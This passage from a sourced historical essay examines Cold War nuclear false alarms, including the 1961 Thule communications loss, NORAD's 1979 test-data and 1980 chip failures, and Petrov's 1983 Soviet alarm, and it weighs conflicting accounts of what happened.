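Phillips adds that SAC radioed a B-52 flying near Thule, whose crew contacted the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place. Chiles also says that SAC checked by short-wave radio. Fryklund mentions neither and says the lines came back after four minutes. The radio checks and the lines' recovery could both have happened. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's claim that only the bomber's message prevented a response is too strong, because Power had not ordered an attack. The bomber would still have been a valuable check, because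 its radio did not depend on the relay station in Colorado.

### Three lines through one relay

Some simple arithmetic shows how much difference a common-cause failure makes. Suppose a command post has three lines, and each is down 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. That amounts to about 32 seconds a year.

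Now suppose all three lines pass through one relay station, which is down 0.1 percent of the time. The relay is ten times as reliable as any of the lines, but when it fails they all fail. The chance of losing everything becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand, which is nearly nine hours a year. Adding a fourth line would make almost no difference. To improve matters much, an engineer would have to make the relay more reliable or route a line around it.

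The same arithmetic applies to how an officer should interpret silence. Suppose that the chance of an attack at a given moment is one in ten million, and that an attack would certainly cut the lines. These numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. If the officer believes the chance of losing all the lines by accident is one in a million, silence raises the chance of an attack to about 1 in 11. If he knows that the lines share a relay, the chance is only about 1 in 10,000. The calculation for the fighter crews at Duluth justified a take-off at 1 in 100, so the false belief that the lines were independent could by itself be enough to send the bombers off.

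SAC could not ignore silence, because an enemy planning a surprise attack on the United States would have had good reason to cut the country's communications. Chiles notes that in May 1961 a group of American radicals dynamited three microwave towers in the West, which interrupted SAC's alert network and briefly raised fears of a Soviet attack. He suggests that this sabotage may have added to SAC's worries in November.

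The filler messages that NORAD was sending by 1980 could reveal at once that a line was broken, but not why. Faulty ones also produced false reports of missiles that year. To find out why a line has gone dead, an officer needs another route to the same place or other evidence of what has happened there.

In May 1967, a solar storm disrupted a set of American surveillance radars. According to *How a 1967 Solar Storm Nearly Led to Nuclear War*, the Air Force thought the Soviet Union was jamming them and began preparing for war, until military space-weather forecasters identified the Sun as the cause. Delores Knipp, a space physicist who led a study of the episode, told CBS News that SAC was readying additional aircraft while the forecasters were still trying to persuade their superiors. The radars had not reported any missiles, but losing a sensor looked like enemy action, as it had in 1961.

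### An alarm for the explosion itself

When SAC lost contact with BMEWS, the telegraph company Western Union was already building a system that could help. The Bomb Alarm System was meant to detect nuclear explosions at likely targets and report them automatically. According to *NUDET, Bomb Alarm and B/C Reporting Systems*, a chapter of a declassified military history, it became operational on 1 September 1962, with sensors at 98 locations in the continental United States and at Thule and Clear. A later history, NORAD/CONAD (1967), gives 97 US locations.

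Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* describes the sensors as small white canisters on top of telegraph poles, with a lens like a lighthouse's that collected light. Each site had three. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* says that Western Union placed them several miles apart around cities and bases, and that photocells behind the lens reacted only to a nuclear flash, not to lightning, sunlight or electrical surges. A nuclear explosion brightens, dims and then brightens again, which makes it easy to distinguish from most other bright lights. computer.rip's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) explains that instruments had used this double flash to recognise nuclear explosions since 1948.

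The sensor could detect the flash and send its warning to a control centre before the explosion destroyed it, because light travels much faster than a blast wave. Light covers five miles in less than 30 millionths of a second, while the blast takes many seconds.

This meant that an explosion should have looked different from a broken line, because an explosion produced a specific message, perhaps followed by silence, and a broken line produced only silence. If SAC had lost the BMEWS signal while the bomb alarm at Thule was still working and had reported no flash, its officers would have had good reason to suspect the telephone lines. If the alarm had also gone dead without first reporting a flash, they would have been almost as unsure whether they faced an attack or a line failure as they were in 1961.

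That second case was a serious weakness, because the alarm relied on commercial telephone and telegraph lines. A power failure in the north-eastern United States in November 1965 left 13 sites temporarily unable to report an explosion. NORAD and the Air Force at first assumed that the sites had lost power, but an investigation found that the relay stations had, so failures at a few shared points had again cut off many sensors. Western Union then began installing diesel generators at all its major relay stations and offered to pay for backup power for one of the three sensors at each site.

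Chiles reports a more dangerous failure during the same blackout, in which the system falsely indicated nuclear explosions in Arizona and South Carolina. The blackout did not reach either state, so it should not have cut power to the sensors there, and the fault was probably in the shared network. The NORAD/CONAD history mentions only the 13 silent sites, and Chiles gives no further details. If he is right, the alarm could, at least occasionally, report an electrical fault as an explosion, the mistake its designers had tried hardest to prevent.

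The Joint Chiefs of Staff still valued the Bomb Alarm System. A study group concluded in 1965 that, if properly set up, it was one of the few systems that might show the size and nature of an attack under all but the worst conditions. The Air Force had tried a more ambitious alternative around Washington, with seismic, optical and electromagnetic sensors, but its data proved unreliable, and planners cancelled the nationwide version in early 1965. In 1966 planners were choosing new sites for the Bomb Alarm System, and NORAD proposed replacing Louisville, Bridgeport and Dallas with military sites in Canada and Alaska.

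### Did a crashing bomber set it off?

In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice near Thule Air Base. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. In a story posted online in 2002, Wentworth claims that the aircraft hit the bomb alarm's cable, which triggered a false report of a nuclear explosion to the United States, and that SAC went on heightened alert because it thought Thule had been bombed.

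The simplest objection to the story is that the Air Force museum says the system operated from 1961 to 1967. That makes the story less likely but does not disprove it, because the museum's dates are not very reliable. The official histories say the system started in September 1962. The museum also lists a sensor site in Britain, although in 1962 NORAD was still hesitating over the cost of the circuits for one. On 1 January 1967 the system still had 99 instrumented areas, and the recent plans were to modify it, not to close it. It could have closed later that year, or the sensors at Thule could have remained in use into 1968.

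The evidence for the story is also weak. Wentworth was repeating what his late friend Gary Moore had told him. Moore had worked in the building where the submarine cable came ashore at Thule, and he said the bomb alarm's wiring passed through it. He saw the crash but could not see SAC's displays. Wentworth says Moore recorded officers' telephone calls afterwards but erased the tapes.

Part of the story may have a simpler explanation. According to Wentworth, the base ordered all outgoing communications shut down immediately after the crash, and the news that night reported that contact with Thule had been lost. That silence might have alarmed SAC even without a report of an explosion. A cut cable should have produced silence too, although the false signals that Chiles describes from 1965 suggest that the system did not always work properly. A false report in 1968 is therefore possible but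 not established. NORAD's logs for that day would probably show whether there was one.

Whether or not the alarm went off, the crash exposed a different weakness. If Phillips's list is right, SAC had used a B-52 near Thule to get around the dead telephone lines in 1961. The radar station was only 12 miles from the air base, and if a bomber had crashed into it, SAC could have lost both the station and the aircraft best placed to check on it.

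## How did a test program and a failed chip produce warnings of mass attack in 1979 and 1980?

In November 1979, and again in May and June 1980, NORAD's computers generated false data and sent it to the other command posts as exact numbers of Soviet missiles. The sensors and telephone lines were working normally, whereas the false alarm of 1960 began when a radar picked up the Moon, and the one of 1961 when telephone lines went dead.

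### What each command post could check

NORAD analysed reports from its warning sensors on a computer system called 427M, inside Cheyenne Mountain. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Air Force conceived the system in 1968 but did not bring it into service until 1979. The National Security Archive describes the system as overworked and says the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, was among those who doubted that the military's worldwide computer network had the capacity NORAD needed. The agency published its own review, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*, in 1981.

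How much an officer outside NORAD could verify for himself depended on the type of missile.

| Sensor | What it would detect | Who received its data directly |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Launches from land and sea | All four command posts |
| Pave Paws radars | SLBMs off the east and west coasts | All four command posts |
| Two older radars in Florida | SLBMs from the Gulf of Mexico | NORAD only |
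| BMEWS | ICBMs, several minutes after launch | NORAD only |
| PARCS radar | ICBMs near the end of their flight | NORAD only |

An officer at SAC could therefore check a report of submarine-launched missiles against two kinds of sensor without relying on NORAD, but could check a report of ICBMs only against the satellites.

The posts could hold three levels of conference: missile display, threat assessment and missile attack. Another kind of call seems to have existed between the last two. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, mentioned a "NUCFLASH" conference that would have connected Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) also lists it separately, although Hart and Goldwater leave it out.

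Odom knew the system well because the White House switchboard connected him whenever a warning reached the lowest serious level, which happened two or three times a year. One threat assessment conference in June 1978 lasted seven minutes, and NORAD traced it to a computer error in PARCS. Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the start because PARCS would be one of the last sensors to detect a real one (Odom, *Daily Report Item*, 1978).

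Odom was less calm about a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. A West Coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. NORAD's "high confidence" could still be correct, because a radar can work properly while tracking something harmless. Odom had noticed this a few weeks earlier, when PARCS accurately tracked another piece of falling debris.

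A conference could also concern real missiles. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. The "fan" of one missile's track, the area it might be heading towards, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing 427M with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. Part of the simulation crossed into the live warning display. The system then sent it automatically, like any other warning, to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data went out for three minutes.

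The test software was run deliberately, but nobody could explain how its output had reached the live display. NORAD's commander told the Air Force's chief of staff in March 1980 that he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had made the error, and he later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced. The usual explanation, that someone loaded the wrong tape, appeared in newspapers at the time after Pentagon briefings, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. A tape may still have been involved, since the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) describes the source as a test tape and as part of a "recorded test scenario", but it is unproven that an operator picked up the wrong one.

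The difference matters because better training can correct a careless operator, but keeping test data out of a live display requires a separate computer for testing. NORAD had already asked for one, but its officers told Senator Hart that the Air Force had turned down the request for "lack of funds".

A simulation made a more convincing false alarm than a broken radar would have, because it was designed to resemble a Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern on the screens as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile fields. The pattern appeared at several command posts at once, which made a local fault seem less likely. But the displays all showed the same set of data, so their agreement was very little evidence of a real attack.

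NORAD sent up ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the president could direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington without the president or the defence secretary. According to the National Security Archive, the fighters were F-106s, the type involved in the intruder alarm of 1962. If the State Department's telegram to allies is right, none carried nuclear weapons this time. The department also said in the telegram that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

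### Six minutes or eight?

Brown gave Carter a long account of the incident, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and rightly began the procedures for a mass raid. An officer at the Pentagon opened a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that a real attack could not have produced. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars, all working normally, detected none. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

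False data from one computer reached every command post, but the posts also had raw data that came directly from the sensors, bypassing that computer. The direct lines were supposed to protect against this kind of failure.

A headline on the National Security Archive's 2020 collection of documents seems to contradict Brown. According to the headline, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation also gives eight minutes, but says NORAD concluded that *no* strategic attack was under way.

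The Foundation's version is much easier to believe. By Brown's account, the conference had already dismissed the warning by the eighth minute. If NORAD had then declared an attack, somebody should have called in the president, and nobody did. NORAD's officers also told Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Perhaps the word "no" was dropped before the headline was written, but that is a guess. Brown's six minutes still don't match the Foundation's eight. Perhaps Brown timed the conference's judgement and the Foundation timed NORAD's formal assessment.

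Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on "full alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered increased alert measures for any US nuclear forces.

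Brown's account is stronger than the later versions. He was writing in secret to a president who could check, and he admitted in the same memo that the launches of the fighters and the command post needed correction. The later versions may have included details from June 1980, when SAC's bomber crews did start their engines. The New York Times reported at the time that missile crews had also gone to a higher state of alert. Missile crews may have heard something in November 1979 that fell short of an ordered alert, but "full alert" is hard to reconcile with what Brown wrote.

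### Brezhnev's protest

The story reached the newspapers within two days, and the Soviet ambassador soon delivered a protest from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, which Secretary of State Vance forwarded to Carter (Vance, 1979). Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that such errors must be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told the president or the defence secretary at the time. Hart later asked NORAD about this too.

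Odom suspected a propaganda campaign timed to influence an approaching NATO decision on new nuclear missiles in Europe, and in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* he recommended a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, asked whether Americans would not also worry if they learned of a similar Soviet alarm. In the same State Department (1979) memo, he wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The United States sent the sharper reply in December, calling Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisting that US forces were under reliable control.

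Odom could have been right about the timing and Brezhnev about the danger. Brown had assured Carter that the error could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and advance warning. That dealt with test data, but the next false warning of attack came from a failed chip.

### Zeros that turned into missiles

In early 1980, the filler message that NORAD constantly sent to test its lines had the same format as a real attack warning. The filler had zeros where a real warning would give the numbers of SLBMs and ICBMs launched. Staff at a post that received zeros knew that the line was working and that NORAD had found no missiles. This design let each message test the format as well as the line, but a single wrong digit could make a routine test message report an attack.

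NORAD's analysis computer passed its results to a smaller machine, a communications multiplexer, which put them into these messages for transmission. A circuit in the multiplexer failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so the false numbers varied from one command post to the next. The fault changed the results after NORAD's computers had correctly found no missiles.

NORAD's own screen received the results by another route, so it never showed the false numbers. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the other posts. The Pentagon and SAC could therefore receive an attack warning, apparently from NORAD, that nobody at NORAD could see.

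A single faulty bit may have been enough. Computers often store a decimal digit as four bits, with 0 as 0000 and 2 as 0010. If the third bit sticks at 1, a zero becomes a 2, and the number of missiles depends on which digit passes through the fault:

0000 → 0002, 0200, 2000 or 2020.

The suspected chip, a 74175, was a common part that stores four bits, which is consistent with one stuck bit turning zeros into 2s. But the screens also showed 9,000 missiles on one occasion and 6 on another. In four-bit binary, 9 is 1001 and 6 is 0110, so one stuck bit cannot turn a zero into either. Perhaps more than one bit was failing, or the official account of random 2s was simplified.

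The figure of 9,000 came from the first incident, on 28 May. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same moment the one at the standby command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Both numbers vanished too quickly for anyone to act on them. NORAD began a technical investigation, but the multiplexer stayed in service.

### The night of 3 June

At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The table combines Hart and Goldwater's account with Brown's memo to Carter and two Department of Defense documents, *False Missile Alert* (1980) and the NORAD chronology *3/6 June False Indications*. Times are approximate.

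| Minutes after the first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 SLBMs, soon rising to 200 | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch |
| 2 | | SAC sounded the klaxon, and crews ran to their aircraft and started engines |
| 3 to 4 | SAC's screen had cleared | NORAD reported all clear, and SAC told crews to shut down engines but stay aboard |
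| 6 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 SLBMs | |
| 14 | Pentagon, shortly afterwards: 220 ICBMs, all marked as having already landed | The Pentagon opened a missile display conference |
| 15 | | NORAD assessed the data as false |
| 24 | | The Pentagon raised the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 28 to 29 | | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
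| 32 | | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

The false data were not very convincing. The numbers changed without following the pattern of an attack, and different posts saw different attacks. The data also showed 220 nuclear missiles landing on the United States, which the Pentagon's staff could tell had not happened. Most important, the displays fed directly by the satellites and radars were empty. Brown wrote that these appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false.

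### Why SAC started its engines anyway

SAC's rule required an alert on any indication of attack, so two missiles on the NORAD display were enough, even though the sensor display was empty. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later, SAC's senior controller acted "in accordance with standard procedures". Brown explained to Carter that SAC took these steps as a precaution, even when it knew the data were ambiguous, to make sure the aircraft survived.

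The rule made sense because crews who waited for certainty might never take off, and starting an engine did little harm. Even a very small chance of attack justified doing so, as it had justified the fighter crews' response to the klaxon in 1962.

An attack of 200 submarine missiles should have been visible to both the satellites and Pave Paws. Both could have missed it only if they, or SAC's connections to them, had failed at the same moment. Unlike the supposedly separate lines that SAC's officers had trusted in 1961, the channels they had in 1980 really were independent. Within seconds, these channels correctly showed no attack, but the officers were under instructions to act without that information. If they had waited briefly to compare the displays, the crews would probably have stayed indoors.

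In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a State Department memo written a week later, Bartholomew (1980) reassured the secretary of state that the computer had only a "burglar alarm function" and no direct role in decisions to retaliate. That was a fair description of the arrangements for launching missiles, but it was less true at SAC, where the alarm sent crews running to nuclear-armed bombers with very little judgement in between, much as an actual burglar alarm had done in 1962.

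### Why the conference became more serious as belief in the attack faded

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes after the alarm began. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post was convinced by then that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater were told that the officer called the conference to end the incident and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

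A threat assessment conference was a strange way to end an alarm, because it also set off the first steps to protect US forces. The Pacific Command sent up its airborne command post, known as Blue Eagle. According to the chronology, NORAD had assessed the data as false about ten minutes before the aircraft took off. Blue Eagle stayed in the air for several hours.

We can only guess at the duty officer's reasons. False missiles were still appearing on some of the screens, nobody knew why, and he may have wanted someone senior to share the decision to ignore them. Brown wrote that the Pentagon asked for a NORAD assessment when it raised the level of the call, which suggests that it wanted a formal statement rather than another verbal assurance. If so, the only way he saw to get an official statement that there was no attack was to use a procedure that also launched aircraft.

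The National Emergency Airborne Command Post responded automatically to the first reports by taxiing into position for take-off at Andrews. By then the Pentagon's consoles no longer showed any submarine missiles, and the senior watch officer ordered the plane to wait. NORAD launched no fighters this time.

After the officers decided that the data were false, there was "an air of confusion" while they searched for the cause. This troubled Hart and Goldwater, who wondered whether the same people could have recognised a real attack behind a stream of false data, and whether any checklist could cover such a case. An enemy who could insert false data might be counting on that confusion.

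### The second start, on 6 June

NORAD had not found the fault, so it set up its computers as they had been on 3 June and tried to reproduce the error. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and a few seconds later the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and the Maryland post's showed 2,020. Two minutes after the first display, SAC sounded the klaxon and its crews started their engines for the second time in four days.

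NORAD engineers had installed a program meant to recognise the error and interrupt the false messages, but it did not catch the new ones. The three main command posts had also set up a continuous secure telephone line, called Voice Tell, so that a person at one post could immediately tell another that its display was false.

SAC's standing instructions had not changed, however. A duty officer who ignored 2,000 missiles because he thought NORAD was running a test would have taken a real risk, since the Soviet Union could attack during a test as easily as at any other time. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms would not lead anyone to ignore a genuine one. NORAD's decision to look for the fault on a system that could still alert the bombers, three days after that fault had sent crews to their aircraft, was more avoidable.

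The officers on the conference call were much quicker this time. They opened a missile display conference at about the moment SAC sounded the klaxon, NORAD gave its formal "no" a minute and a half later, and the conference closed within another minute. Nobody escalated it to a threat assessment conference, which shows that such an alarm could be ended without one. The White House note *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written to Brzezinski the same day, confirms that the airborne command post at Andrews did not move. False missiles kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC held its alert until they stopped, 17 minutes after the first display.

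### Which night did Brzezinski's telephone ring?

The most famous story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. According to Gates, as quoted by the National Security Archive, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told Odom to confirm the launch and make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time and said the other warning systems showed nothing.

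Accounts disagree about when Brzezinski received the calls. Gates blamed an exercise tape, and in 2012 the National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979. In a 2013 interview described in WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, Brzezinski said 19 November, but no such alarm is known from that date. Kimball dates the calls to 3 June 1980, as does Eric Schlosser, a historian of nuclear accidents, whose version, quoted by Boing Boing (2016), begins with a report of 220 missiles.

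The June date is much more likely, mainly because of the time of day. The alarm of 3 June began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington. Phillips's list of nuclear mishaps puts the November alarm at 8.50 a.m., when Brzezinski was very unlikely to be in bed. The alarm of 6 June came in the afternoon. Odom took a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, but it concerned a single missile, and his memo makes clear that nobody connected Brzezinski to the call.

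The numbers also fit the June alarm. SAC's screen showed 200 submarine missiles and then 2,020 ICBMs, a total of 2,220, close to the 2,200 in Gates's account. Schlosser's 220 matches a figure on the Pentagon's display. In November the total was reportedly 1,400. Brzezinski's question about SAC's planes makes more sense in June too, since SAC's crews were in their aircraft that night. The exercise tape does belong to November, but Gates or Brzezinski could easily have merged two alarms seven months apart.

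The June date may leave little time for the three calls. If the switchboard connected Odom only when the threat assessment conference began, he had about eight minutes to make them all, and he was passing on numbers that staff at the command posts no longer believed. He was certainly listening that night. A second headline from the National Security Archive's 2020 collection quotes him on the June conference: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". Odom wrote most of his memos to Brzezinski, and if he wrote this one to him too, the remark is an odd one to make to a man he had woken three times. The calls probably still took place on 3 June, but they may have been less dramatic than Gates described.

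### What the Air Force changed

Immediately after 6 June, NORAD stopped using the multiplexer and switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Hart and Goldwater then listed four main changes.

NORAD added programs that followed each message through its preparation and checked that the output matched the input. It also installed a display in its own command post of what it was sending to the other command posts, so that an officer who took a worried call from SAC could see the same numbers SAC was seeing. The filler message now reported only the state of the line, without missile counts, and any message that did contain counts set off an alert at NORAD. SAC told its duty officer that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

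The last change was to the rule that had led SAC crews to start their engines because of a wrong digit. In the NORAD chronology's stricter version of the change, SAC would not act until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or SAC had received data directly from the sensors. On 13 June, Brown was still telling Carter that any warning, false or not, would force SAC to take precautions.

The engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a digit changes in between, the two results almost always differ. This catches a fault like the one in June only if the sender calculates the number before the message enters the multiplexer. Otherwise the number would be calculated from digits that were already wrong, and the results would match. The Air Force also inspected more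 than 3,000 wires in 427M and corrected the wiring errors it found. NORAD finally got its separate test facility, electrically and physically isolated from Cheyenne Mountain. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months went through in less than two months.

The engineers may not have found the exact part that failed. The Pentagon told reporters that a 46-cent chip was to blame, and Ford Aerospace, one of the contractors, agreed after analysing the failures. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Four examinations had ruled out the obvious explanation, tarnish on the chip's pins. The fault was almost certainly in the multiplexer, because NORAD's own display was correct but the outgoing messages were not. It remained unknown why the chip had failed and whether anything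 else had failed too.

Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, and he relied on the people who read the displays to catch it. *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo Odom sent to Brzezinski a few days after the June alarms, argued that the military should not be left to investigate itself. Odom compared the US nuclear war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He thought Carter should pay for command posts and communications that could survive an attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his own choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

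## Can a false warning become a launch under today's nuclear postures?

The false alarms of June 1980 sent American crews to their bombers, but nobody asked the president to decide anything. Whether a false warning could lead to a launch depends on what leaders plan to do when they receive one, and Soviet plans seem to have differed from American ones. Soviet planners expected to fire only after the first warheads had exploded, so the alarms from Moscow's warning system in 1983 and 1995 were probably further from a launch than popular accounts suggest. Those accounts credit one man's calm judgement with preventing nuclear war each time. It is less certain that Russia would still wait for warheads to explode before firing.

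### Sunlight that looked like missiles

Oko, the Soviet network of infrared warning satellites, formally entered service in December 1982. Nine months later it had seven working satellites on long, elliptical orbits. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would show up against dark space instead of warm ground. But at that angle, sunlight could sometimes bounce off high clouds into a sensor.

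That is the usual explanation for the alarm shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983. Pavel Podvig, who runs the independent Russian Nuclear Forces Project, puts more of the blame on the software. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he writes that investigators reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The two explanations are compatible, since the software had to mistake the glare for a missile before anyone saw a warning.

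Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command centre near Moscow. A siren went off and the word "LAUNCH" lit up in red. The computer rated the detection "high reliability" (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). The system then reported more missiles, five in all, and the display changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

It is unclear how the computer arrived at its rating. Presumably it measured how closely the signal matched a missile's flame. If the program made no allowance for reflected sunlight, a bright enough reflection could receive a high rating even with no missile present. Odom had noticed a similar problem with NORAD's "high confidence" in October 1979.

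Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. The picture was a useful check on the software, but it did not come from a second kind of sensor. Ground radars could provide that separate check, but only several minutes later, when any missiles would have come into view. Physics Today reports that the radars showed nothing unusual.

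Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and later gave several reasons. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and the alarm showed only five. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had produced false alarms before.

His reasoning was good, but it would not have worked against every false alarm. In November 1979, NORAD's screens reportedly showed 1,400 missiles because the test data imitated a full attack. An officer who relied on the number of missiles would have had no reason to doubt that warning.

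### What Petrov's report could have changed

The computer sent the alarm automatically to the command post of the early-warning army, and the alarm apparently continued through the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, the military's central headquarters. Petrov therefore could not have held it back, although *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) reports that he later said he had refused to pass it to Moscow. He added his judgement that the alarm was false, and this went up the same chain.

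If the General Staff had believed the alarm, several steps would still have separated it from a launch. The table follows Podvig's reconstruction.

| Step | Who would act | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Conference call | The General Staff's duty officer | Connect the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff |
| Preliminary command | The leaders on the call, through portable terminals known as Cheget | Make it physically possible to send a launch order |
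| Confirmation | Sensors and command posts | Establish that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory |
| Launch order | The national leadership, or a backup command post if the leaders were dead or cut off | Fire the missiles |

In peacetime, the Soviet system was physically incapable of executing a launch order until a preliminary command unlocked it, and only the national leadership could authorise that command. Petrov worked several levels below the leadership. Podvig thinks officers above Petrov would probably have recognised the alarm as false whatever he reported, and that the worst plausible result was a preliminary command.

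That would still have been a serious step, because it would have unlocked the forces and authorised a backup command post to launch under certain conditions, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Petrov may therefore have spared his leaders a dangerous decision, even if he did not prevent a war. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983*, 2022).

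Other Soviet alarms had already reached the General Staff without starting this sequence. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing his equipment to a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm went to every higher command centre, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a radar system processed a calibration track based on a US missile as if it were real. NORAD made a similar mistake with its own test data eight months later.

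In the mid-1970s, a fault automatically generated an order for the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces and its subordinate command centres to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed. The rest recognised the order as a mistake, which is reassuring about this fault but raises the question of how many would have obeyed a real order.

### Why Soviet planners meant to wait

Podvig's argument depends on the claim that the Soviet Union would not have launched on warning. Much of his evidence comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked on strategic weapons for the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture* (2019) reproduces notes that Khromov wrote by hand in a copy of a book on Russian nuclear forces. He distinguished three kinds of strike:

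- *vstrechnyy udar*, a launch before any enemy warhead lands
- *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, a launch during the attack, after the first explosions
- *otvetnyy udar*, retaliation after riding out the attack

Western writers have often translated the middle term as "launch on warning", but Khromov insisted that such a strike could be ordered only after nuclear explosions on the country's territory. This discrepancy may explain part of the disagreement about Soviet policy.

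In the late 1960s and early 1970s, when a high-level commission settled a dispute between missile designers, the Soviet leadership considered launch on warning but rejected it in favor of retaliating after an attack. The Soviet Union had no radars as far forward as the American BMEWS radars, which were close to the path of Soviet missiles, and satellites would not have given its leaders much more time to decide. American missiles were also not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos.

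In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was under way. It hardened missiles to fly through the effects of nearby nuclear explosions. Khromov thought this programme, especially its electronics, had cost as much as the hardened silos of the previous decade. The Soviet Union would have had less need of such missiles if it had planned to launch before the first impact.

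Soviet planners also accepted heavy losses. According to one document that Podvig cites, the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who believed that had little reason to fire before they knew whether an attack was real.

This case is stronger than the one for the popular story, but it is far from conclusive. Podvig says that documentary evidence on Soviet accidents is virtually nonexistent, and Khromov died in 2007. The system also made it technically possible to launch on warning once the leaders had issued the preliminary command. David Hoffman of the Washington Post disagreed about the doctrine in 1998, writing that Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union both launch on warning and a plan to retaliate after an attack. US senator Roberts had the article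 printed in the Congressional Record (Roberts 1998, *NATO Expansion*).

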